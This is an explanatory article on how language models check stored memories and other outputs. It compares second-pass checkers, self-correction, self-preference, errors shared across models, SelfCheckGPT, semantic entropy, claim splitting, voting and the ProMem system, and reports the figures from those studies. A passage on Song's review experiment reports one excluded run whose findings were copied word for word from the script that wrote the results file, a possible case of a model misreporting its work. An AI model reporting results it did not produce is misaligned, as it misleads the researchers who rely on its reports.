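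In a larger test of a related task, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*) asked 14 models to find planted errors in agents' logs. In one example, a tool returned the ID number 5 for an author and the altered log reported it as 8. As when checking a memory, the model had to compare a statement with the record in front of it. Half of the logs contained an error, so guessing would score 50%.

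| Checker | Accuracy on English logs | Accuracy on Chinese logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.6% | 45.6% |

On the English logs, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely beat Llama 3.3 70B, which was one of the weakest checkers in Liu and Zhao's test. Stronger models had a much larger advantage on a separate task, finding false statements about the world, where Gemini scored 84.9% and Llama 63.5%. That task depends on knowledge, which helps little in deciding whether a particular user said "might".

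The low scores on the logs may partly reflect flaws in the test. Human reviewers judged 92% of the planted changes valid in a sample of the English logs, but only 84% in the Chinese ones. Some changes were also debatable. In one, an agent looking for an Australian actor's films decided to try Australian productions first, which the test counted as an error.

The models also failed differently from Liu and Zhao's checkers. On average, the models flagged roughly 80% of the logs with errors, so their low accuracy means that they also flagged many sound logs. A memory checker like this would store fewer errors but discard much of what users had really said. The difference may be because Qiu and colleagues asked the models to look for errors, while Liu and Zhao asked whether the evidence supported the memory.

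Qiu and colleagues also ran the 14 models on 693 logs with natural errors. Models that caught more of the planted errors tended to catch more of the natural ones (correlation 0.87), but overall accuracy on the two sets was only weakly correlated (0.17). Models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may well be better checkers, but a high score on planted errors would not be enough to show that.

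## Why does the checker miss what the writer got wrong?

A checker that misses 20% of the errors in a test may miss far more of the errors a writer makes in practice. The figure that matters is the conditional miss rate, which is the chance that the checker misses an error given that the writer made it. The share of facts that end up wrong in memory is

P(writer errs) × P(checker misses | writer errs)

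The second term equals the checker's average miss rate only if the checker's misses are unrelated to the writer's errors. The example below uses invented numbers for a case where both models fail on the same facts.

| | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of facts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Facts the writer gets wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Checker's miss rate | 80% | 5% | 20% |
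| Writer's errors that get through | 64 | 1 | 65 |

In this example, the checker misses 65 of the writer's 100 errors, although it would miss only 20% in a test with one planted error in every fact. The rate is higher because the writer makes most of its errors on the hard facts, where the checker is weakest, and not because the checker is biased toward the writer.

Two model reviewers tended to miss the same errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of the errors overall, but 69% of the 94 that Claude missed and only 38% of the 56 that Claude found. If their misses had been unrelated, the two models together would have found about 96 errors, but they found 85. Both models were checkers, so these counts don't directly measure how often a checker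 misses a writer's errors.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared answering with checking. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, 48.5% of all verdicts were wrong, but the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Leniency explains some of this gap, because a checker that accepts everything errs only on wrong answers.

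The rates that Liu and Zhao measured on unaltered memories are already conditional on the writer having made a mistake, because the errors in those memories came from the writers. We can't tell from these rates why the checkers missed so many errors. Researchers have proposed several explanations, each with its own remedy.

### Text the model treats as its own

A model may leave an error alone because the error appears in its own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by putting the same mistake in two places. In one of the simplest items, the question is 1 + 1, and the wrong answer 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model then continues, and Tsui records whether it reaches the right answer. The measure is

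blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot score of 0% means that the error's location makes no difference, and a score of 100% means that the model never corrects the error when it is in its own reply. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%. A model with this score that corrected 90% of the errors in users' messages would correct about 32% of the same errors in its own replies. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4%.

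Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often have corrected the error but didn't. Tsui attributes this to the datasets commonly used to teach models to follow instructions, which contain very few examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples rich in such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

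Reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Some even corrected errors in their own replies slightly more often than errors in users' messages. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its replies with its reasoning mode off, 84% with it on, and 87% with it off and "Wait" added.

The blind spot explains less about the mistakes that models make on their own. When Tsui took such mistakes from three small models and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest, whether the text appeared as their own or the user's.

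A second pass normally presents the memory as material to check, which is the remedy for the blind spot. Liu and Zhao's checkers received each memory in a new prompt beside its evidence and still accepted most of the unsupported ones, so the blind spot can't account for most of those misses. It may matter more when a system asks the writer to reconsider a memory within the same reply. "Wait" might help there, but Tsui tested it on math and simple puzzles rather than on memory.

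### The influence of the writing session

When a model reviews a text in the same session in which it wrote it, it may also miss errors because the instructions, drafts and reasoning that led to the text can make them look justified. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 planted errors, five in each of 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude reviewed each text under four conditions.

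| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Recall is the share of planted errors that the review found, precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error, and F1 combines the two. Reviewing in a fresh session with only the text was clearly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but its small lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Every condition found less than 30% of the errors.

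Song ran each condition three times but excluded one run of the single same-session review. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file, so the model may not have generated them. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review would have been statistically significant. Song's revised paper withdraws the broader claim that fresh sessions beat single reviews.

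Even the fresh session's advantage over a second review varied between runs. The fresh session scored 37.2%, 25.0% and 23.7% in its three runs, while the repeated review scored 18.7%, 22.5% and 23.9%. Fresh sessions wrote their reviews in English, and same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring program looked for matching Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted what the fresh sessions found.

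The planted errors are also a weak test of the explanation. According to Song's logs, Claude inserted them in separate sessions, so the original session contained no reasoning behind them. A memory writer that misreads a remark may leave behind its reasoning for the misreading, which could influence a later review more strongly.

A fresh session is harder to arrange for checking memory than for checking code. When an agent summarizes its own work, the session is also the source, so a checker that can't see it can't tell whether the summary is faithful. A system can show the checker the source without the writer's reasoning and earlier drafts, but none of the memory studies described here tests whether this helps.

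### Favoring one's own output

A model may prefer text that resembles its own, even in a fresh session with the author's name hidden. This preference is hard to measure because, as a 2026 study of self-preference tests found, a judge's uncertainty can look like favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* shows that a judge that can't answer a hard question may choose its own wrong answer at random. The study controls for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, so the judge's own text isn't among the choices.

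Jin and colleagues controlled for similar problems by having all six of their models judge one another's wrong answers. They adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A wrong answer that would otherwise have a 50% chance of being accepted would have about a 70% to 90% chance when the model judged its own work.

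The models favored their own correct answers too, but their preference for their wrong ones was 7 percentage points stronger on average. Much of this preference may come from repeating the mistake rather than from recognizing familiar text. When the models answered the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so hiding the first answer isn't enough to make the second one independent.

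*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested self-checking more widely, using 37 models on math, logic and knowledge questions. It measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

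In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues compared before and after reasoning training, the trained models solved more problems but also accepted more of their own wrong answers. One likely reason is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for older families. Errors in a finished answer have then already survived one check by the same model, so another check catches fewer of them. This is compatible with Tsui's results, which concern errors that a model can still correct before it finishes answering.

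*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer when it was wrong and the alternative was right. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced this tendency.

How far these findings apply to memory is uncertain. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on math and logic, where a solution can be easier to check than to find, and smaller gains on questions of fact, where checking requires much the same knowledge as answering. A memory checker has the relevant facts in its prompt, so it doesn't need to have learned them in training. But checking a memory requires much the same interpretation of the conversation as writing it, with no shortcut like substituting a solution back into an equation.

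### Errors that different models share

If a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, a checker from another developer helps only where its mistakes differ from the writer's, and many of them are the same. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so this doesn't prove that the models reason alike, but a checker that would have given the same wrong answer still marks it as correct.

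Models in that dataset agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often when they shared a developer, but more than 5 points more often with each one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Two of the best models from rival companies may therefore share more errors than their separate origins suggest. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

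The writer's ability also affects how hard its errors are to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking advanced math, three leading models more easily spotted errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with errors in Gemini's answers. Self-preference could explain Gemini's difficulty, but not GPT-5's. Yin (2026) concludes more generally in *Grading the Graders* that another model's answer is external evidence but not independent evidence.

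A model from a different developer can still help. In Song's experiment with planted errors, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 32.3% and Claude in a fresh session reached 28.6%, though that difference could be chance. The benefit was clearer when Song combined two reviews. A Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

Some of that 14-point gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the texts where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 56.6% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4%, not a significant difference. The main result also comes from a favorable set of runs, since mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors across the three runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

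The type of text may matter as well. Claude had the highest F1 on code, but on the tutorials every review by another developer's model scored higher than every Claude review. Memories resemble tutorials more than code. However, Song didn't test whether these differences in scores could be due to chance.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also found that the benefit of a second model depends on which two models are paired. It scored methods of spotting wrong answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the weak model OLMo-7B answered and the more accurate Mistral-7B was the second model, Mistral's best signal scored 0.883, compared with 0.774 for OLMo's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B answered and the only slightly more accurate Llama-3-8B was the second model, Qwen's own uncertainty scored higher (0.823 versus 0.748).

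An outside checker can also introduce errors. By Song's keyword-based count, about 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms reflected what those models had or hadn't learned. In most of these, the reviewer said a real feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. A memory checker that made the same mistake might reject an accurate memory about a recently released product.

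No study described here compares checkers from the writer's developer with checkers from other developers on the same memories. But Liu and Zhao's results show that using a checker from a different developer isn't enough. Their three checkers came from Alibaba, Google and Meta, so at least two were from a different developer than any given writer, and each one accepted more than half of the unsupported memories in every setting.

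Using two checkers would probably catch more errors, as it did for Song, but it would also reject more good memories. If each checker keeps 90% of supported memories and the system stores only what both accept, it will keep between 80% and 90% of them. Asking one checker several times, as Zhang and Li do, is even less likely to help with shared errors.

### Asking the wrong question

A checker may also miss an error because it was told to look for something else. In the Lyon example, a checker told to look for false or misleading text could confirm that the conversation was about moving to Lyon and accept "is moving". Kwon argues that ordinary measures of factual accuracy also miss such errors, because the main claim survives and only its hedge or source disappears.

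The remedy is to ask the model narrower questions. Kwon shows a model one sentence at a time and asks whether the sentence contains a hedge and whether it attributes the claim to someone. The model must quote the words that justify its answer, and an ordinary program then compares the source with the memory, so the model never has to decide whether the memory as a whole is acceptable. On sentences that other researchers had labeled, this method found 79% of hedges and 60% of attributions, compared with 62% and 45% for a word list, with little change in precision.

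These results show that a model recognizes more ways of expressing doubt than a word list contains. They don't show that the narrow question works better than a broad one, because Kwon didn't ask the same model a broad question about those sentences. Kwon also tested detection of hedges and attributions in single sentences, not detection of errors in memories. In Kwon's tool, the model's answer can only soften a warning the program has already raised, so it reduces false alarms without catching more bad memories.

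Kwon tried another narrow question on real memories, asking whether the source supported each sentence and again requiring a quotation. The model caught 8 of the 27 memories that contained invented or inferred material, and 6 of its 14 warnings were false alarms. The test was small, so the margin of error is wide, but the narrower question clearly didn't solve the problem.

Poor instructions can't be the whole explanation either. Under the same criteria, Claude Haiku 4.5 did far worse on Kwon's real bad memories than on the constructed ones. Even with Liu and Zhao's explicit rule about links between facts, Qwen accepted most false links when the evidence was spread out. Longer lists of requirements can also make a checker reject good memories.

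The checker may need a question about the exact detail that would make the memory wrong. Jin and colleagues tried this with medical images. When a model's fresh answer differed from the one it had accepted, they turned the disagreement into a specific question about the image, such as which side a finding was on. The model then answered without seeing either of the earlier answers. This exposed 23.9% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct ones.

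For the Lyon memory, a similar question would be "Had the user decided to move, or was the move only possible?" A system could find such questions by having the writer produce several drafts and comparing them. If one draft has "might move" and another has "is moving", the checker can look up that specific point in the source. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists exposing disagreements and looking up specific points among the reasons a model can catch its own errors without changes to its weights. The method would fail if every draft contained the same mistake, and none of the memory studies described here has tested it.

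## Do other ways of asking the model again work better?

In a second pass, a model judges a finished memory. Extra calls can instead have the model criticize and rewrite its draft, answer questions about it, write the memory several times, or debate other models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks other than memory, because researchers developed most of these methods in 2023 and 2024 to improve answers to questions. The examples below use the draft "User is moving to Lyon in spring for a new job", which leaves out the user's "might" and "if the job comes through".

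### Critique and rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model alternate between criticizing its own output and rewriting it. For the Lyon memory, the method would work like this:

1. The model drafts the memory.
2. It reads the conversation and the draft, then writes feedback, such as "The user only said they might move, and the job isn't certain."
3. It rewrites the draft, with its earlier drafts and feedback still in the prompt.
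4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback reports no problem or it reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the original experiments.

Scores on seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest on tasks where quality was a matter of preference, such as making a chat reply more engaging. On math problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the math problems was that everything looked good. Checking a memory is closer to the math task, because one wrong detail is easy to miss in a fluent sentence.

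In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. They found that this self-review could make answers worse.

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
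| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school math | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 of the math questions, so its drop was 13 questions. On math, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process at a correct answer, GPT-4 improved to 97.5%, but this method requires already having the answers, which makes the model unnecessary.

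Some of the original gains also came from poor first prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write a sentence containing a long list of required words. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1. Developers of memory systems should therefore improve the writer's instructions before adding a review. In Kwon's test, telling the writer to keep hedges and attributions removed most of the wrong decisions based on hearsay.

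*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. Self-correction worked when the parts of an answer were easy to check separately, when reliable feedback came from outside the model, or when developers had trained the model on large amounts of correction data. Models could usually fix an error given good feedback, but struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

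A newer experiment fits this explanation. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) had a program check equations while three models solved symbolic math problems. When the two sides of an equation didn't match, the program reported the mismatch to the model without giving the solution. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points. About 82% of the gain for Qwen3-30B came from problems it solved only some of the time without the checks, so the model could often repair a mistake once the program pointed it out.

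Despite the negative results, models do sometimes correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* that a range of open-weight models often corrected errors planted in their own reasoning, even without training in long reasoning. Huang and colleagues used models from 2023, and many newer models are trained to recheck their work. But a planted error interrupts reasoning that the model might otherwise have completed correctly, whereas a memory writer that misread the conversation may misread it again during the review.

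### Questions about the draft

ChatGPT once listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. Asked separately where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, built a method on this difference:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the facts in the draft.
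3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It revises the draft to fit the answers.

For the Lyon memory, the questions might be "Has the user decided to move?" and "Does the user have the job yet?" The model would use the conversation to answer no to both, then restore the "might" and the condition to the memory. In the original experiments, the model had no source and answered from what it had learned in training.

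On questions that asked for a list of people, the share of Llama 65B's names that were correct rose from 17% to 36%. The average number of wrong names per question fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method did better on short biographies, where the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4% while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Going by these averages, the model removed about half of the unsupported facts and only about a twentieth of the supported ones.

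Hiding the draft helped, but in the biographies an extra call that compared each answer with the draft and flagged contradictions helped more. The supported share was 60.8% when the model could see its draft while answering the questions, 63.7% when it couldn't, and 71.4% with the extra call.

The form of the question may matter too. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the names were correct with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. That is a small difference on a test of 55 questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. A second pass usually uses a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the conversation support this memory?"

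An open question can still repeat the writer's mistake. "Where is the user moving in spring?" assumes the move, and the answer, "Lyon", matches the draft. Because the questions come from the draft, they are also unlikely to reveal what it omits. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that without outside data, the model may confirm a wrong answer from its own faulty knowledge. Giving the model the conversation solves that problem only if the model reads it correctly.

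### Comparing several drafts

A model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it makes up. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this tendency to find errors without any outside source. The model answers the same request N more times, and a further call judges whether each new answer supports a given sentence in the first one. The sentence's score is

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

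where x is 0 if the new answer supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't, and 0.5 if the judge gives no clear verdict. Suppose the writer produces ten more drafts of the Lyon memory from the same conversation. If four say that the user is moving and six say that the user might move, the original draft scores 0.6. The system could then reject it or look up the disputed point.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, using 20 extra samples for each. It ranked sentences by how likely they were to contain an error, with an average precision of 93%. Random ranking would have achieved 73%, because nearly three-quarters of the sentences contained an error. On the harder task of finding entirely invented sentences in passages that weren't invented throughout, the method's average precision was 53%, compared with 30% for random ranking.

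Two drafts can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning before measuring how much they disagreed. Two answers belong to the same group only if each implies the other. "User might move" doesn't imply "User is moving", so those drafts belong in separate groups, provided that the model doing the grouping notices the hedge. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is

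H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The table gives the result for some possible sets of ten drafts.

| "Might move" | "Is moving" | "Has moved" | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible value for ten drafts is ln 10, or about 2.3. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, divides by this maximum, which would turn 0.94 into 0.41. The score measures only disagreement, so ten drafts that make the same error look as reliable as ten correct ones.

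Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored a wrong answer higher than a right one 79% of the time. Showing the model several alternatives and then asking whether its answer was true ranked the two correctly 70% of the time. This is evidence that agreement among repeated answers can be a better signal than the model's own verdict, but only for questions the model answers from its training. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors with them. A model writing memory has its source, and its errors may be of a different kind.

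*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) calls semantic entropy state of the art and tries to reduce the computation needed to generate so many answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that semantic entropy isn't reliable on its own, because small changes to a model can shift the probabilities of its answers.

### One claim at a time

A single verdict on a long memory can overlook one wrong detail among several right ones. Claim splitting has a model break the memory into short statements and judge each against the source. The Lyon draft would become:

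- The user is moving.
- The destination is Lyon.
- The move is in spring.
- The user has a new job.
- The move depends on the job.

A careful judge would reject the first and fourth statements. The system could then discard the memory or have the writer correct those two statements.

Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to check GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They had to split the biographies into claims, 150 in total, because two complete biographies can differ just by covering different parts of a person's life. They then had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much GPT-4's new answers disagreed with one another and with the claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

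Kamoi and colleagues explain that this kind of task suits self-checking because checking one item in a list is easier than producing the whole list correctly. The same advantage applies to a memory that contains several unrelated facts, but not to one about how facts are connected, because the connection can be lost when the memory is split. In Liu and Zhao's test, two of three models caught none of the unsupported links this way. Elimelech and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their math checker, which tests each equation separately and so misses the error when a correct calculation starts from a mistaken premise.

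Splitting a memory into claims also means rewriting it, which can introduce new errors. From the accurate memory "User might move to Lyon in spring if the job comes through", a model might extract "User has a job offer". The judge would rightly reject that claim, and the system would lose an accurate memory because of an error made in splitting. Even with perfect splitting, more claims give the judge more chances to reject an accurate memory, much like the longer checklists that Liu and Zhao tested.

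### Voting and debate

In voting, a system collects several answers and takes the most common one. Debate adds a step in which each model reads the others' answers and may change its own. For the Lyon memory, three models would each judge whether the conversation supports it. In a debate, if one model's answer pointed out the word "might", the other two could take it into account.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on school math problems, using GPT-3.5 throughout. Each debate used three copies of the model and two rounds of discussion. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

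| Total answers generated | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate and voting both improved on a single answer, but voting did better for the same number of answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate helped by bringing the answers into agreement, which voting does with less computation, and not by having copies of the model correct one another. The experiment used one old model, so it doesn't show how well debate between different, newer models would work.

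The success of voting on math probably doesn't carry over to memory checks. Wrong answers to a math problem tend to scatter while right ones agree, but a memory check has only two possible verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported", so all the wrong votes agree too. Voting helps only if each checker is right more than half the time. In Liu and Zhao's test with more history, the three checkers caught 19%, 23% and 10% of the unsupported memories. If their misses were independent, a majority vote would catch only about 8%, far fewer than the best checker alone. Rejecting a memory when any of the three called it unsupported would catch about 44%, but would keep only 85% of the supported memories.

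### Mistakes that repetition can't remove

Simple math shows what repeated verdicts can and can't fix. Let s be the score a memory deserves, and suppose a checker's kth answer is

sₖ = s + b + eₖ

Here b is a bias that affects every answer, and eₖ is random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If the random errors are independent, the average of K answers has an expected squared error of

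b² + σ²/K

Averaging the scores from five passes cuts their variance to a fifth and leaves the bias unchanged. The next table applies this to an unsupported memory, whose correct score is 0. The system accepts memories with an average score of at least 0.7, and individual scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Checker's long-run average score | Accepted after 1 answer | After 5 answers | After 20 answers |
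|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 31% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 69% | 87% | 99% |

Asking the checker repeatedly makes its scores more consistent. This helps if it typically scores an error just below the threshold for storage, but if it typically scores it above the threshold, the system becomes more likely to store the error. This may be why Zhang and Li gained so little from asking their checker ten times instead of once.

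Averaging across different models also has a limit, because Kim and colleagues found that models share many of their errors. If each answer's random error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average can't fall below ρσ², however many answers are averaged.

Asking a model the same question again can miss mistakes that it repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) had LLaMA3-8B answer questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so semantic entropy, which measures how much answers differ in meaning, was zero. The paper proposes training the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that SelfCheckGPT can also miss repeated mistakes.

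Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these errors "stubborn hallucinations". To detect them, they try adding noise to the model's internal representation of a question and measuring how strongly its gradients (the signals used to adjust a model in training) react. They theorize that well-learned facts withstand this noise better than memorized errors. The method outperformed entropy-based tests in their experiments, but it needs access to the model's weights. It is also designed for facts learned in training, whereas a user's plans appear only in the conversation.

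Errors that follow other errors may be harder to detect as well. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined long answers by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When one unsupported claim directly followed another, the second had 28–34% lower semantic entropy than the first. Follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common in total. If a model wrongly writes that the user is moving to Lyon, it may then add, with little sign of uncertainty, that they need an apartment there. The study compares average scores, though, so it doesn't give the share of errors that a detector would miss.

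Rewording the question can expose some mistakes that a model repeats when asked the same way each time. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when the question is put in equivalent words from those that recur under every wording. (It calls the recurring errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary at random.) Ten answers to one prompt could all share an error caused by its wording, so a system that asks several times should probably vary the wording. For errors that persist when the wording changes, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) suggests filtering the training data or checking claims against outside knowledge.

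Models that write memory also seem to make persistent errors. In Kwon's test, nearly all the extraction models recorded the same casual remark as fact, so comparing their memories would have revealed little disagreement.

### With and without the source

A checker that still has the conversation can search it for the word "might". Zhang and Li say the main difference between their memory check and earlier tests of agreement is that the model can judge a memory against known evidence instead of relying on what it learned in training.

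To measure how much a source helps, Manakul and colleagues had the same model compare GPT-3's sentences with either 20 more samples from GPT-3 or the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. For whole passages, the correlation with human ratings was 0.78 with the samples and 0.86 with the article. On the harder test of finding invented sentences, average precision was 53% with the samples and 65% with the article. The two methods were about equally good at finding sentences with any error. A single paragraph can't confirm everything in a longer biography, though, and a conversation is a more complete source for a memory drawn from it.

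Agreement tests don't work for private facts once the conversation is no longer available. Suppose a system asks the model ten times whether the user is moving to Lyon. If the stored memory is in the prompt, the model will probably say yes every time, because the prompt contains the claim being tested. Without the memory, the model lacks the information to answer and may give ten different guesses or decline. The test would therefore pass nearly every memory when the memory is in the prompt and almost none when it isn't, whether or not the memories were true.

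After the source is deleted, a model can still use general knowledge to catch an impossible memory, such as one that puts Lyon in Spain. Comparing the memory with others may reveal a conflict, but not which version is correct. Neither check can confirm that this user decided to move, so the system has to check whether the source supports a memory before deleting that source.

The table below assumes that the source is still available. "Extra calls" means calls after the first draft.

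| Method | What it uses | Extra calls | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and rewrite | Draft and source | Two per round | Problems the model notices on rereading, including omissions | Plausible errors; it may also spoil a correct draft |
| Chain-of-Verification | Draft to write the questions, source to answer them | Two, plus one or two per question | Details the model gets right when asked separately | Omissions, and errors that the questions take for granted |
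| SelfCheckGPT | Draft and new drafts from the same source | 20 drafts in the original test, plus 20 comparisons per sentence | Details that vary between drafts | Mistakes repeated in most drafts |
| Semantic entropy | Several drafts from the same source | About ten drafts, plus comparisons of meaning | Points on which the drafts disagree | Mistakes repeated in nearly every draft |
| Claim splitting | Draft and source | One, plus one per claim | A wrong detail among right ones | False links between facts, and omissions |
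| Voting | Draft and source | One per verdict | Occasional misreadings | Errors that most verdicts miss |
| Debate | Draft, source and the other models' answers | Nine with three models and two rounds | Errors that one model notices and the others accept | Errors that all the models miss |

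## Do checks tied to the source, to fixed rules or to later behaviour do better?

A check can do better when it looks for one well-defined kind of error, but it misses other kinds. In one of Kwon's tests, fixed rules caught 19 of 20 bad memories, while the better of two model judges caught 10. When Kwon examined memories written from business email, 27 of the 29 bad ones contained invented details or unwarranted inferences, which those rules can't detect. Other designs test each claim against a single passage, delete anything without a source, or use an agent's later behaviour as the check.

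### Testing each claim against one turn

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "I might move to Lyon" entails that the user is considering a move, but not that the user is moving. An entailment model is a classifier trained to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. It is much smaller than a general language model and doesn't generate text.

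Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, describe ProMem, a memory system that tries an entailment model first and turns to a language model only for what remains:

1. The system finds the conversation turn that best matches the memory.
2. The entailment model compares the two. If the turn entails the memory, the system keeps it.
3. Otherwise, a language model splits the memory into single claims.
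4. The entailment model compares each claim with the same turn, and the system keeps the claims that the turn entails.
5. A language model reads each remaining claim beside the turn and either revises or discards it.
6. The system puts the surviving claims back together.

Given "User is moving to Lyon in spring for a new job", this process could keep the destination and the season but change "is moving" to "might move".

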